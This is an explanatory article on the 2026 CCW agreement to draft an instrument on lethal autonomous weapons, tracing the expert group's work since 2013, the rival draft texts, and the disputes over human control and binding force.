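# The 2026 UN agreement to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028

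## The weapons convention and the terms of the dispute

On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to spend the next two years drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. Autonomous weapons can find and attack a target by themselves once someone has activated them. Most of the states wanted binding law. Countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept binding limits, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement leaves this dispute unresolved, because an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will choose between the two only after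 the drafting is over.

### How the convention works

The CCW consists of a framework treaty and five protocols. The framework sets out how states join, amend and add to the treaty. All the prohibitions and restrictions on weapons are in the protocols, each of which deals with one kind of weapon. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) describes this design, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, as a way to keep up with new weapons technology. It worked that way at least once, in 1995, when states banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. The table gives the number of states that had accepted each protocol by March 2025, from UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

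| Protocol | Adopted | Subject | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays | 121 |
| II, as amended | 1980, amended 1996 | Mines, booby traps and similar devices | 107 |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

The totals differ because no state has to accept every protocol. The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) requires a state that joins to accept at least two and lets it accept others later. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent, and it binds only the states that consent. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore become law for twenty countries, none of them a major military power. If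 some of those countries fought in a war that also involved a state outside the protocol, they would still be bound by it in their conduct toward one another. Any of them could withdraw on a year's notice, but a state at war when the year ran out would stay bound until the fighting ended.

The convention's Review Conference, normally held every five years, examines how the treaty is working and sets its future programme. It divides its work between two main committees. At the second conference, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (2001), one committee reviewed the convention and its existing protocols, and the other considered proposals for new ones. The seventh Review Conference reached the agreement of November 2026.

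In most other years the states parties hold a shorter annual meeting. Much of its business is dates, budgets and the choice of chairs, and the 2025 meeting did little else. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that the regional groups had trouble finding a chair for that meeting, and that the eventual nomination depended on cutting it to a single day. But annual meetings can also make major decisions. The 2023 meeting wrote the mandate under which the current draft rules were developed, and the November 2003 meeting adopted Protocol V. States would not have to wait for the next Review Conference to adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons.

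The Group of Governmental Experts, here called the expert group, does the drafting. Its members are government delegations, not independent specialists, and every state party may take part. The International Committee of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations attend as observers. Under the 2023 mandate the group met for ten days a year. It can draft and recommend provisions, but only the states parties, at an annual meeting or a Review Conference, can turn its text into a protocol.

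### Consensus, and why it works as a veto

All of these bodies decide by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) explains that in disarmament talks this means no state formally objects, which is a lower bar than unanimous approval. A delegation can criticize much of a text on the record and still let it pass, but one formal objection stops a decision. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the chair asked whether delegates wished to confirm the rules of procedure and went on: "I see no objections. It is so decided," according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026).

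The treaty does not state the consensus rule. Article 8 covers reviews, amendments and new protocols, but Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out that the word "consensus" appears nowhere in it. The article even lets a majority of at least eighteen states call a conference to consider a new protocol. Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only requires the conference to take its decisions in accordance with Article 8. The firmest statement came from the president of the 2001 Review Conference, who affirmed that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and never by vote. The rule therefore rests largely on practice, so someone could perhaps make a legal case for voting. But the working assumption is that all states parties must agree before the convention gains a new protocol, as the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain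 Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* states. The rule is unambiguous for the expert group, whose 2023 mandate explicitly required consensus.

A state that opposes a treaty therefore has several chances to stop it. It can refuse the mandate to negotiate, object to provisions while the expert group is drafting them, or block the finished text when it comes up for adoption by the states parties. It can also delay a meeting before substantive discussions begin. In November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the participation of observers, and the states parties met informally instead, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. In September 2026 Russia allowed the rules to be confirmed on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would make no accusations against states.

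States lose their veto only at the last stage, once a protocol exists. A state that dislikes the protocol can then stay out, but it cannot prevent others from joining. This partly explains why early decisions that look like quibbles over procedure draw so much resistance.

There is a serious case for requiring consensus, which has helped to keep militarily powerful countries in the CCW. Ebo and Prizeman note that many governments think security agreements need it to be credible and to work in practice. Limits on autonomous weapons would achieve less if the countries building them had left the convention. But consensus also lets a handful of countries block the rest. Human Rights Watch (2021) complained that a few states had prevented progress on autonomous weapons and incendiary weapons at the sixth Review Conference. Consensus can also hide how many countries oppose a proposal, because when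 one delegation objects, others that agree with it can stay quiet and let it take the blame.

### Binding and non-binding texts

A protocol is a treaty. A government accepts it through a formal act, in many countries after a vote in parliament, and is then bound by it under international law. If the government violates the protocol, other parties have a legal claim against it.

A political declaration is a public statement of what governments intend to do. Guidelines set out good practice, for instance on how to test a weapon or train its operators. Neither needs ratification, so both can take effect quickly and attract governments that would never sign a treaty. A government that ignores them may lose standing with its allies, but it has not broken the law. Armies can still write such texts into manuals and training, and negotiators often reuse wording that everyone has already agreed on.

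Governments can also easily disown non-binding commitments. Ebo and Prizeman quote Russia's position that it has no legal or even political obligation to follow a set of voluntary UN guidelines for managing ammunition, and that it does not intend to comply. They also describe a 2001 UN conference on the illicit trade in small arms. Governments had first envisaged it as a negotiation on a binding instrument, but it produced a political programme instead, which is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

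An instrument's strictness does not depend on its legal force. A non-binding declaration could be stricter than a binding protocol if it condemned all autonomous weapons that target people and the protocol did little more than repeat existing law. The expert group has had the main options before it since 2018. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an online overview of the group's work, lists a binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. The group's chair for 2020 wrote in a summary that these options do not necessarily exclude one another. States could, for example, issue guidelines first and negotiate a protocol later.

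### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage a target without further human intervention. Identifying a target means recognising that something belongs to a class, such as tanks or radar stations. Selecting means choosing a particular tank, and engaging means attacking it. CCW documents add the word "lethal", and the exact wording became one of the main disputes in the drafting from 2024 to 2026.

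Israel's Harpy, a flying munition from the 1990s, fits the definition well. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there until it detects a radar signal that matches its programming, then dives on the source. People choose the area and the type of target, but not the individual radar. A weapon can therefore meet the definition without modern artificial intelligence, although AI greatly widens the range of things a weapon can recognise.

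A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses the target. An American MQ-9 Reaper can fly much of its route automatically, but its crew sit at a ground station, watch the video from its cameras and decide what to strike and when.

Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. The US military's Project Maven began as a programme to pick out objects of interest in drone footage for human analysts. If a commander orders a strike on something the software has flagged, the commander has selected the target, at least formally. That may mean little when a person has a few seconds to approve each suggestion, and campaigners tend to treat such software and autonomous weapons together. After the November agreement Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the coalition Stop Killer Robots, spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the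 targeting cycle", which is much broader than the functional definition.

Some weapons are hard to classify as either autonomous or human-controlled. A pilot may mark a vehicle on a screen and leave the drone to finish the attack alone if jamming cuts the radio link. A human selected that target, but in the last seconds only the drone's software can check whether the drone is still following the same vehicle.

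### The law of war as it stands

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already limits how armies may use any weapon. Most of the argument concerns four of its rules, all of which appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. That protocol is separate from the CCW's own protocols.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. A weapon that targets people may therefore have to tell a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle.

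Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two.

The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

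The duty to review new weapons applies earlier, when a state develops or acquires one. The state must determine whether international law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances. Each government carries out its own reviews and need not publish them. The United States, which never ratified Additional Protocol I, reviews its weapons under national policy.

Governments broadly accept that this body of law covers autonomous weapons, as the expert group recorded in its first report in 2017, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Suppose a commander launches a weapon to search for armoured vehicles along a road empty of civilians. Twenty minutes later it finds one, but a bus has pulled up alongside. A drone crew would see the bus and could hold fire. The law requires an attack to be called off "if it becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive, but this duty is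 hard to apply to an autonomous weapon because there may be nobody watching.

According to Jurist, Russia answers that existing law already governs such technology. On that view, a commander may not launch a weapon whose effects cannot be kept within the law, and the expert group's 2019 report also said that states must not use weapons incapable of complying. At the Review Conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. They want a text that specifies which of those decisions a person must make.

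## 2013 to 2023: from expert discussions to a mandate for draft elements

The states parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked the chair of their annual meeting to convene informal talks among experts. This committed governments only to discussion. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and, according to Digital Watch, reported back to the states parties each time. They drafted no rules, but in 2016 they agreed on recommendations for further work. The fifth Review Conference set up the expert group that December.

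The group started work in 2017. Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", according to *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (Bruun, 2022), a review for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who later chaired the group, recalled in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to UN delegates, that it had at first treated the subject as a future concern.

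### The eleven guiding principles

The group's main achievement in its early years was a list of guiding principles. It drew up ten in 2018 and added another in 2019, and the states parties endorsed all eleven that year.

Several principles restate existing duties. International humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and governments must check whether a new weapon would be lawful. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and armed forces must operate them within a chain of human command. Under other principles, governments should assess risks during design and testing, and guard against hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the technology. States should also consider how such technology could help armies comply with the law, a point the United States has often made.

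Under the remaining principles, new measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, negotiators should not describe the weapons as if they were human, and the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. Governments that wanted to keep the talks in Geneva later cited this last principle.

The principle added in 2019 calls for enough "human-machine interaction" to ensure that a weapon is used lawfully, but allows this interaction to take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life. One government could satisfy it by having an operator approve every attack, while another could argue that careful testing and a commander's decision to launch were enough.

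The principles did not settle the main dispute. They did not define an autonomous weapon or prohibit any particular kind, and the group adopted them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Its 2019 report listed the type and degree of human involvement among the questions for further work, along with bias in the data used to build the weapons' software.

### The Sixth Review Conference

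The group's mandate ran out in 2021, and many delegations hoped that the Review Conference in December would decide what came next. The group met for twenty days that year, more than in any previous year. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that states first adopt a political declaration and then give the group a new mandate. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), his draft would have had the group "negotiate an instrument".

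Bruun reports that the United States and others objected to the word "instrument" because they thought it implied a preference for a treaty, even though it can mean a non-binding text. India, Turkey and the United States also considered the draft declaration too far-reaching. Russia rejected the whole plan and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. The group ended its last session with a few agreed paragraphs and no recommendation on its future, and the chair had to issue the substantive text as his own summary.

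The dispute moved to the Review Conference, which met from 13 to 17 December. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed forty countries that had called for new international law, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. The list also included China, which supported only a ban on using the weapons, not on developing them. The forty were less than a third of the CCW's members, so the claim that a majority wanted a treaty also relies on statements by regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries.

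Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for blocking negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but this won little support. Russia held that existing law was sufficient, though it could accept a non-binding manual. Cuba had called for a treaty, but in the next yearly review, also titled *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Vincent Boulanin, also of SIPRI, names it with Russia and India among the opponents of the chair's draft.

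The conference adopted a compromise that delegates had reached in informal consultations. The group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the existing protocols. It received ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported that experts did not see the compromise as a mandate for substantive work on binding law.

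*Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) reports that Austria doubted that something was better than nothing on such an urgent matter. The United States replied that disappointment was not failure and that multilateral diplomacy meant continuing to work until everyone agreed. Sixteen states said in a joint statement that countries should use a veto "responsibly and seldom". Ten of them, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, were not on Human Rights Watch's list of declared treaty supporters, so the frustration had spread well beyond that group.

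### The rival texts of 2022 and 2023

The group's next session opened in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Russian delegation asked for a postponement, arguing among other things that Western sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days of argument, the chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, made the meeting informal, which at least let delegations discuss the written proposals. Boulanin counts ten such proposals by the end of the July session.

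Eleven states, seven of them Latin American, submitted a complete treaty text, the *Draft Protocol VI* (2022). It is based on "meaningful human control". Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon effectively, intervene, and abort its operation. The draft covers development, production, possession and transfer as well as use. It would also forbid reliance on data sets that can perpetuate social biases, and require states to keep a register of their autonomous weapons.

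The central prohibition has a drafting flaw. It applies to weapons that are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with humanitarian law or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the ban would not cover a weapon outside human control if its use were otherwise acceptable. The sponsors probably intended a broader ban, since the same article also requires human control over every weapon with autonomous functions.

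The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom started from the view that existing law needed to be explained rather than expanded. Their *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022) drew heavily on conclusions that the expert group had already agreed. In March 2023 they turned the principles into *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a proposal that Poland later joined. The articles are written like a treaty, with numbered provisions and frequent use of "must", but the last one states that they create no legal obligation.

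Seven European states, including France and Germany, took a position between the two in a *Working paper* (2022). The table compares the three approaches.

| | Draft Protocol VI | European working paper | US-led draft articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on states that join | Not specified | None |
| Main prohibition | Weapons for attacks outside meaningful human control, subject to the second condition described above | Weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command | Weapons designed to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which no commander or operator is responsible |
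| Human role after launch | Supervise, intervene and abort | Approve substantial changes to the mission; deactivate the weapon where technically feasible | Monitoring is one precaution a commander may choose |
| Oversight | Annual reports and meetings of the parties | National investigations and reviews after use | National investigations and incident reports |

The practical difference is clearest for a munition like the Harpy, which searches an area for radar signals. If its crew could not call it back after launch, they would lack meaningful human control under the draft protocol, however carefully they had chosen the area. Under the US-led articles, the launch could be lawful if the commander had good information about civilians nearby, the weapon was reliable enough, and its effects could be anticipated and controlled as the law requires. The articles also suggest that commanders may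 need to consider using an autonomous weapon as a precaution when it would put civilians at less risk than the alternatives.

### How the two-tier approach took hold

The three texts were more alike than their sponsors' speeches suggested. All of them took the two-tier approach, ruling out some weapons and setting conditions for others.

The idea had gained ground in 2021, before any of these drafts. France and Germany suggested banning "fully" autonomous weapons and regulating "partially" autonomous ones, but several delegations doubted that anyone could draw a workable line between levels of autonomy. The International Committee of the Red Cross instead proposed to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and to place strict limits on the rest. By the end of the year, Bruun saw agreement forming that rules should depend on how armies use a weapon, and that states should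 prohibit any weapon that cannot be used lawfully.

Papers from 2022 turned this outline into provisions. The European states asked the group to seek consensus on a two-tier approach, and in July the United States accepted that this approach was compatible with its own proposal. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* (2022) found that the vast majority of participating states supported the approach.

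The structure succeeded partly because governments could agree on it while disagreeing about almost everything in it. The United States and its partners wanted to prohibit only weapons that existing law already ruled out. Argentina and the State of Palestine also wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, but France, the Netherlands and Switzerland had questioned in 2021 whether such a limit was legally feasible. Few armies would want a weapon outside their own chain of command, so the European ban on weapons "completely outside human control" was less strict than it sounds. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 8* (2022), Ireland warned that bans on systems "beyond the pale" were a useful start but not the entire answer.

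Whether the rules should be legally binding remained just as contentious. The head of the US delegation repeatedly said that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the rules before deciding whether to make them binding. The delegation cited a precedent for voluntary texts, the Montreux Document, which sets out good practice for states that deal with private military companies. Switzerland replied that voluntary measures could supplement binding rules but not replace them. The US argument had some merit, since negotiators can hardly judge whether to accept a treaty before they know its contents. But it also allowed opponents of binding rules to put off the question indefinitely.

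The July 2022 session produced almost nothing in writing. Russia, Cuba and to some extent India spent much of their speaking time on formalities, and participants agreed on a recommendation to "intensify" the consideration of proposals.

The 2023 sessions went somewhat better. Damico drafted a report with both prohibitions and detailed conditions for use. According to Boulanin in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, the draft would have prohibited weapons whose effects a user could not anticipate and control. Austria, Ecuador and Cuba wanted to add that weapons must be predictable, explainable and traceable, while Russia wanted to delete the sentence. The group settled on repeating its 2019 statement that states must not use weapons incapable of lawful use.

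Another provision would have required that users be able to interrupt or disable a weapon where feasible. The United States and the United Kingdom objected that existing law doesn't require this for any other weapon. The agreed version says only that "control" is needed to uphold the law. Austria regretted that the word "human" before "control" had been dropped. Most of the language on accountability was also cut, including a mechanism for investigating incidents, which India opposed.

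The surviving text still had a rough two-tier structure. It ruled out weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and for the others it called for operator training and limits on targets, duration and area of operation. All states parties had now accepted this structure in a consensus report, although its prohibition was close to a tautology.

### Pressure from New York

Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile begun to work outside the CCW. In October 2022 Austria read a statement on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, on behalf of seventy states, including the United States. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a regional conference at which Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for a binding instrument. Later that year UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee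 of the Red Cross jointly urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The deadline had no legal force, but it gave campaigners a date against which to measure the CCW's progress.

Austria and 26 other countries then sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on the subject. The First Committee approved it on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Israel and Türkiye were among those abstaining. The resolution asked Guterres to collect governments' views and report back in 2024, and it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda.

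The size of the majority is a poor measure of support for a treaty, because the resolution did not call for negotiations. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted for it on condition that it recognised the expert group as the main forum, Boulanin notes. The resolution mattered more as a warning that the General Assembly could take the work further if the Geneva talks failed. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single government could block it.

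### The mandate of November 2023

The states parties met from 15 to 17 November, two weeks after the vote, still without a new mandate for the expert group. In May the United States had argued that the existing mandate left enough room for further work, while Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument. Damico had suggested that the group "develop a single set of measures", but the United States and a few others questioned even that.

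At the start of the meeting, Russia objected to letting observers speak in formal sessions. It did not change its position after a full day of debate, so delegates met informally. They negotiated the mandate behind closed doors and partly after hours, when the UN's energy-saving system switched off the lights, according to Varella and Acheson (2023) in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*.

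The resulting mandate instructed the group to write, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the group was also to consider "other possible measures" and take into account the example of existing protocols.

The talks were closed, so each side's reasons for agreeing have to be inferred largely from the text. Supporters of a treaty got the word "instrument", which the United States had resisted in 2021, and a requirement that the group write provisions, which they could later use in a protocol or take to another forum. Opponents got an explicit assurance that the instrument need not be a treaty. They also kept their veto over every element and had agreed only to components of a text, not to negotiations on the text itself. For countries that preferred the CCW to the General Assembly, a working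 expert group was the best argument against moving the talks to New York.

Critics thought supporters of a treaty had gained very little. Varella and Acheson wrote that the caveats gave "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". In den Bosch, who had to carry out the mandate, called it "a carefully crafted formula" and acknowledged that a binding treaty would exceed it. But the mandate required the group to produce a single text, whereas previous mandates had let it finish a year with a list of everyone's proposals.

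It also gave the group three years, its longest term so far. The group was to finish before the end of 2025 if possible and report to the seventh Review Conference in 2026, the year by which Guterres and the Red Cross wanted a treaty. Even if the group finished on time, it would deliver only draft elements, and states would need another consensus decision to negotiate a treaty from them.

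## 2024 to September 2026: the draft elements and what was cut from them

The expert group now had to write a single text. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who chaired the group for all three years, gathered proposals at the first session of 2024 and presented a synthesis of them at the second. The synthesis became known as the rolling text because he kept revising it as delegations commented. In September 2026 he told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the text had helped delegations move "from political positioning to legal, military and technological consideration". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of that meeting, also records what many governments thought of the final result.

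In den Bosch divided the text into sections called boxes so delegates could debate one topic at a time, such as the definition of an autonomous weapon or accountability. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025, some of which covered only one or two boxes. Full versions followed in December 2025 and June 2026. He also consulted informally between sessions. In January 2026, for example, he explained his latest changes to observers in an online meeting (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

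The expert group, which UN documents abbreviate to GGE on LAWS, began its last year with the draft of 18 December 2025. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the caveat that the group had "provisionally found consensus" on the wording, but that nothing was agreed until everything was. A government could therefore accept one provision while holding out for changes to another, and could reopen any sentence until the last night.

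### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The first of the text's five parts describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Diplomats called this a characterisation rather than a definition because they wanted to be free to change it. The text allows states to modify the characterisation later or exclude certain types of system.

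The wording became narrower after the first drafts. The November 2024 version, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) quotes, covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. The December 2025 version covers only systems that identify, select and engage a target. The earlier wording arguably covered a drone that loses its radio link and finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has marked, because the drone must still identify the vehicle. The later wording probably does not cover that drone, because it has not selected the vehicle.

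Two clarifications close possible loopholes. Under the first, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the parameters of its targets. Otherwise a government could argue that the crew of a Harpy had chosen the target when they loaded the radar signatures. Under the second, a weapon that can kill still counts as "lethal" when an army uses it only to injure people or destroy equipment.

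One phrase was still in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark disputed wording. It would have limited the characterisation to the CCW and to these elements, making the characterisation harder to reuse in another forum.

### Existing law and the prohibitions

The second part states in general terms that international humanitarian law applies whatever the technology, covers both the development and the use of autonomous weapons, and places obligations on states and people, "not on machines". It adds that where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". These statements place no new obligations on armies, but they rule out the argument that a new technology falls outside the law.

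The third part begins by forbidding the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also forbids using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. These provisions apply existing rules to a new kind of weapon.

Another prohibition, which addresses autonomy more directly, bars armed forces from using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. A weapon that is lawful over open sea could therefore be unlawful in a town. The group had failed to agree on a similar provision in 2023, so its return was one of the main gains of the new text.

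The last prohibition reads more like a treaty article than anything else in the draft. It said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep or transfer a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. Most of humanitarian law concerns what armies do in war, but this provision would have applied to factories and arms exports in peacetime.

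### Context-appropriate human judgement and control

For weapons that are not prohibited, the central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the meaningful human control that treaty supporters had long asked for with the term "judgement" from US policy. Judgement can mean a commander's assessment, before launch, that an attack would be lawful, while control suggests a continuing ability to affect what the weapon does. "Context-appropriate" means that the necessary human role varies with the situation, so a ship's defences against incoming missiles could operate with less human involvement than a weapon searching a city.

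The phrase was acceptable to many governments partly because it was so elastic. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025, and the chair had written a background paper on the subject. Much therefore depended on the five measures that the draft listed underneath it:

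- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular the effects of its targeting functions. Ethical considerations receive "due regard".
- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for instance by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation.
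- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and only against "military objects".

If a commander followed these measures, someone would have to decide before a drone was released over a front line what it could attack, where, for how long and how many times. The software could not change those decisions in flight, but nobody would have to approve each target. The measures are also introduced by "should", which in diplomatic drafting makes them recommendations.

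The word "human" was contentious. In the final session Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". Without it, "control" could mean control by another machine, or merely that the weapon works within its programmed limits. Human Rights Watch also wanted delegates to keep the provision that only a person may change a weapon's targets and mission.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted stricter rules on targets, including a ban on weapons that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it also regretted that the July 2026 draft no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

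### Testing, legal review and accountability

The fourth part covers a weapon's whole life cycle. States should review the legality of a new autonomous weapon, and again after any modification that significantly affects its targeting functions or expected effects. The second review matters more for autonomous weapons than for most other weapons, because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

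States should also test the weapons, using realistic simulations of the places where they will operate, and train commanders and operators in what the weapons can and cannot do. They should reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets, and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Under the draft, states should take these measures "in addition to their legal obligations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for those words to be deleted because the campaign wanted the measures themselves to become legal obligations. The wording is also odd because one of the measures, reviewing new weapons, is already a legal obligation for parties to Additional Protocol I.

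By June 2026 the text had also gained wording on how the weapons should perform. According to the ICRC, the July draft required their operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Users should be able to foresee how a weapon will behave and depend on it to behave that way, and investigators should be able to reconstruct how it reached a decision and understand why. Brazil later said that every earlier version of the rolling text had included references to reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December version does not use these words. Under that version, people need only be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects.

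The fifth part, on accountability, uses stronger verbs. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states "must" ensure that individuals are accountable for how they use autonomous weapons. States must also have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated humanitarian law. The group had cut language on investigations in 2023, and the new version left investigations to each government. Other measures, such as controls that operators can understand and clear instructions for personnel, are only recommended. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed this part but argued that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it.

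### From 42 states to a majority

On 5 September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 countries. They considered the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" and were ready to start within the CCW, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The statement changed the argument about timing, because opponents of negotiations had always been able to say that the text was not ready, and 42 governments now said it was ready enough despite its flaws.

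In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than seventy states in favour of negotiations based on the text, including 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW, just over half. During the last session Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties, so group statements account for much of the total. Ireland, which had helped coordinate Brazil's statement, told the preparatory meeting that a majority of states parties now wanted negotiations.

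The counts come from Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, but they are based on governments' public statements. They are an inexact measure of support for a treaty, because the 42 states asked for negotiations on "an instrument", and a government could sign that request while still undecided about whether the instrument should be legally binding. The majority also could not outvote anyone, because decisions required consensus.

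### The last session

The expert group met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair had circulated a draft report on 7 July, with the elements rewritten as numbered paragraphs. He had also tried to keep the argument about future talks separate from work on the text. In March, he said he did not plan to discuss arrangements beyond September, according to a United Nations transcript. He opened the final session by describing the group's task as "nothing less, but also nothing more" than its mandate, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript.

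On Thursday, with a day and a half left, he presented a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript of that morning's meeting, shows that he had already removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. Some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought "should" would be worse, since it could turn existing obligations into advice. He said manufacturing and transfer could be taken up again in negotiations on an instrument.

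The draft still included the wording on predictability and reliability. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms in humanitarian law and that no common interpretation existed. But he had kept the paragraph because he considered it important to many other delegations, and had added an explanation of the terms.

Most of the delegations that spoke before lunch were willing to accept the result. South Korea's delegate said the group had arrived, not just that it was "almost there", and Canada accepted the text as it stood. Switzerland and Brazil called it a possible basis for agreement but warned against weakening it further. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss of the manufacturing paragraph, and Belgium added that the text could only be built up from there.

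Russia welcomed the draft as a step towards consensus but said that several points needed more work. The United States was satisfied with its structure and thought it a robust enough basis for further discussion, but said that the text had to state any legal principle accurately and make clear when it was not stating one. The US delegate called this a technical exercise. The chair, himself a lawyer, agreed that the group had to get the law right but warned against overdoing it.

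Discussion of the paragraphs on human judgement and control moved to an informal meeting that evening. No formal session took place on Friday morning. In the afternoon the chair read out an agreed understanding of the characterisation, and Turkey put its reservations on record. The chair then suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline while formally remaining on the same day, and return at 7.30 that evening. This probably explains why official accounts date the adoption to Friday 4 September, while *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in Arab News, says countries agreed on Saturday.

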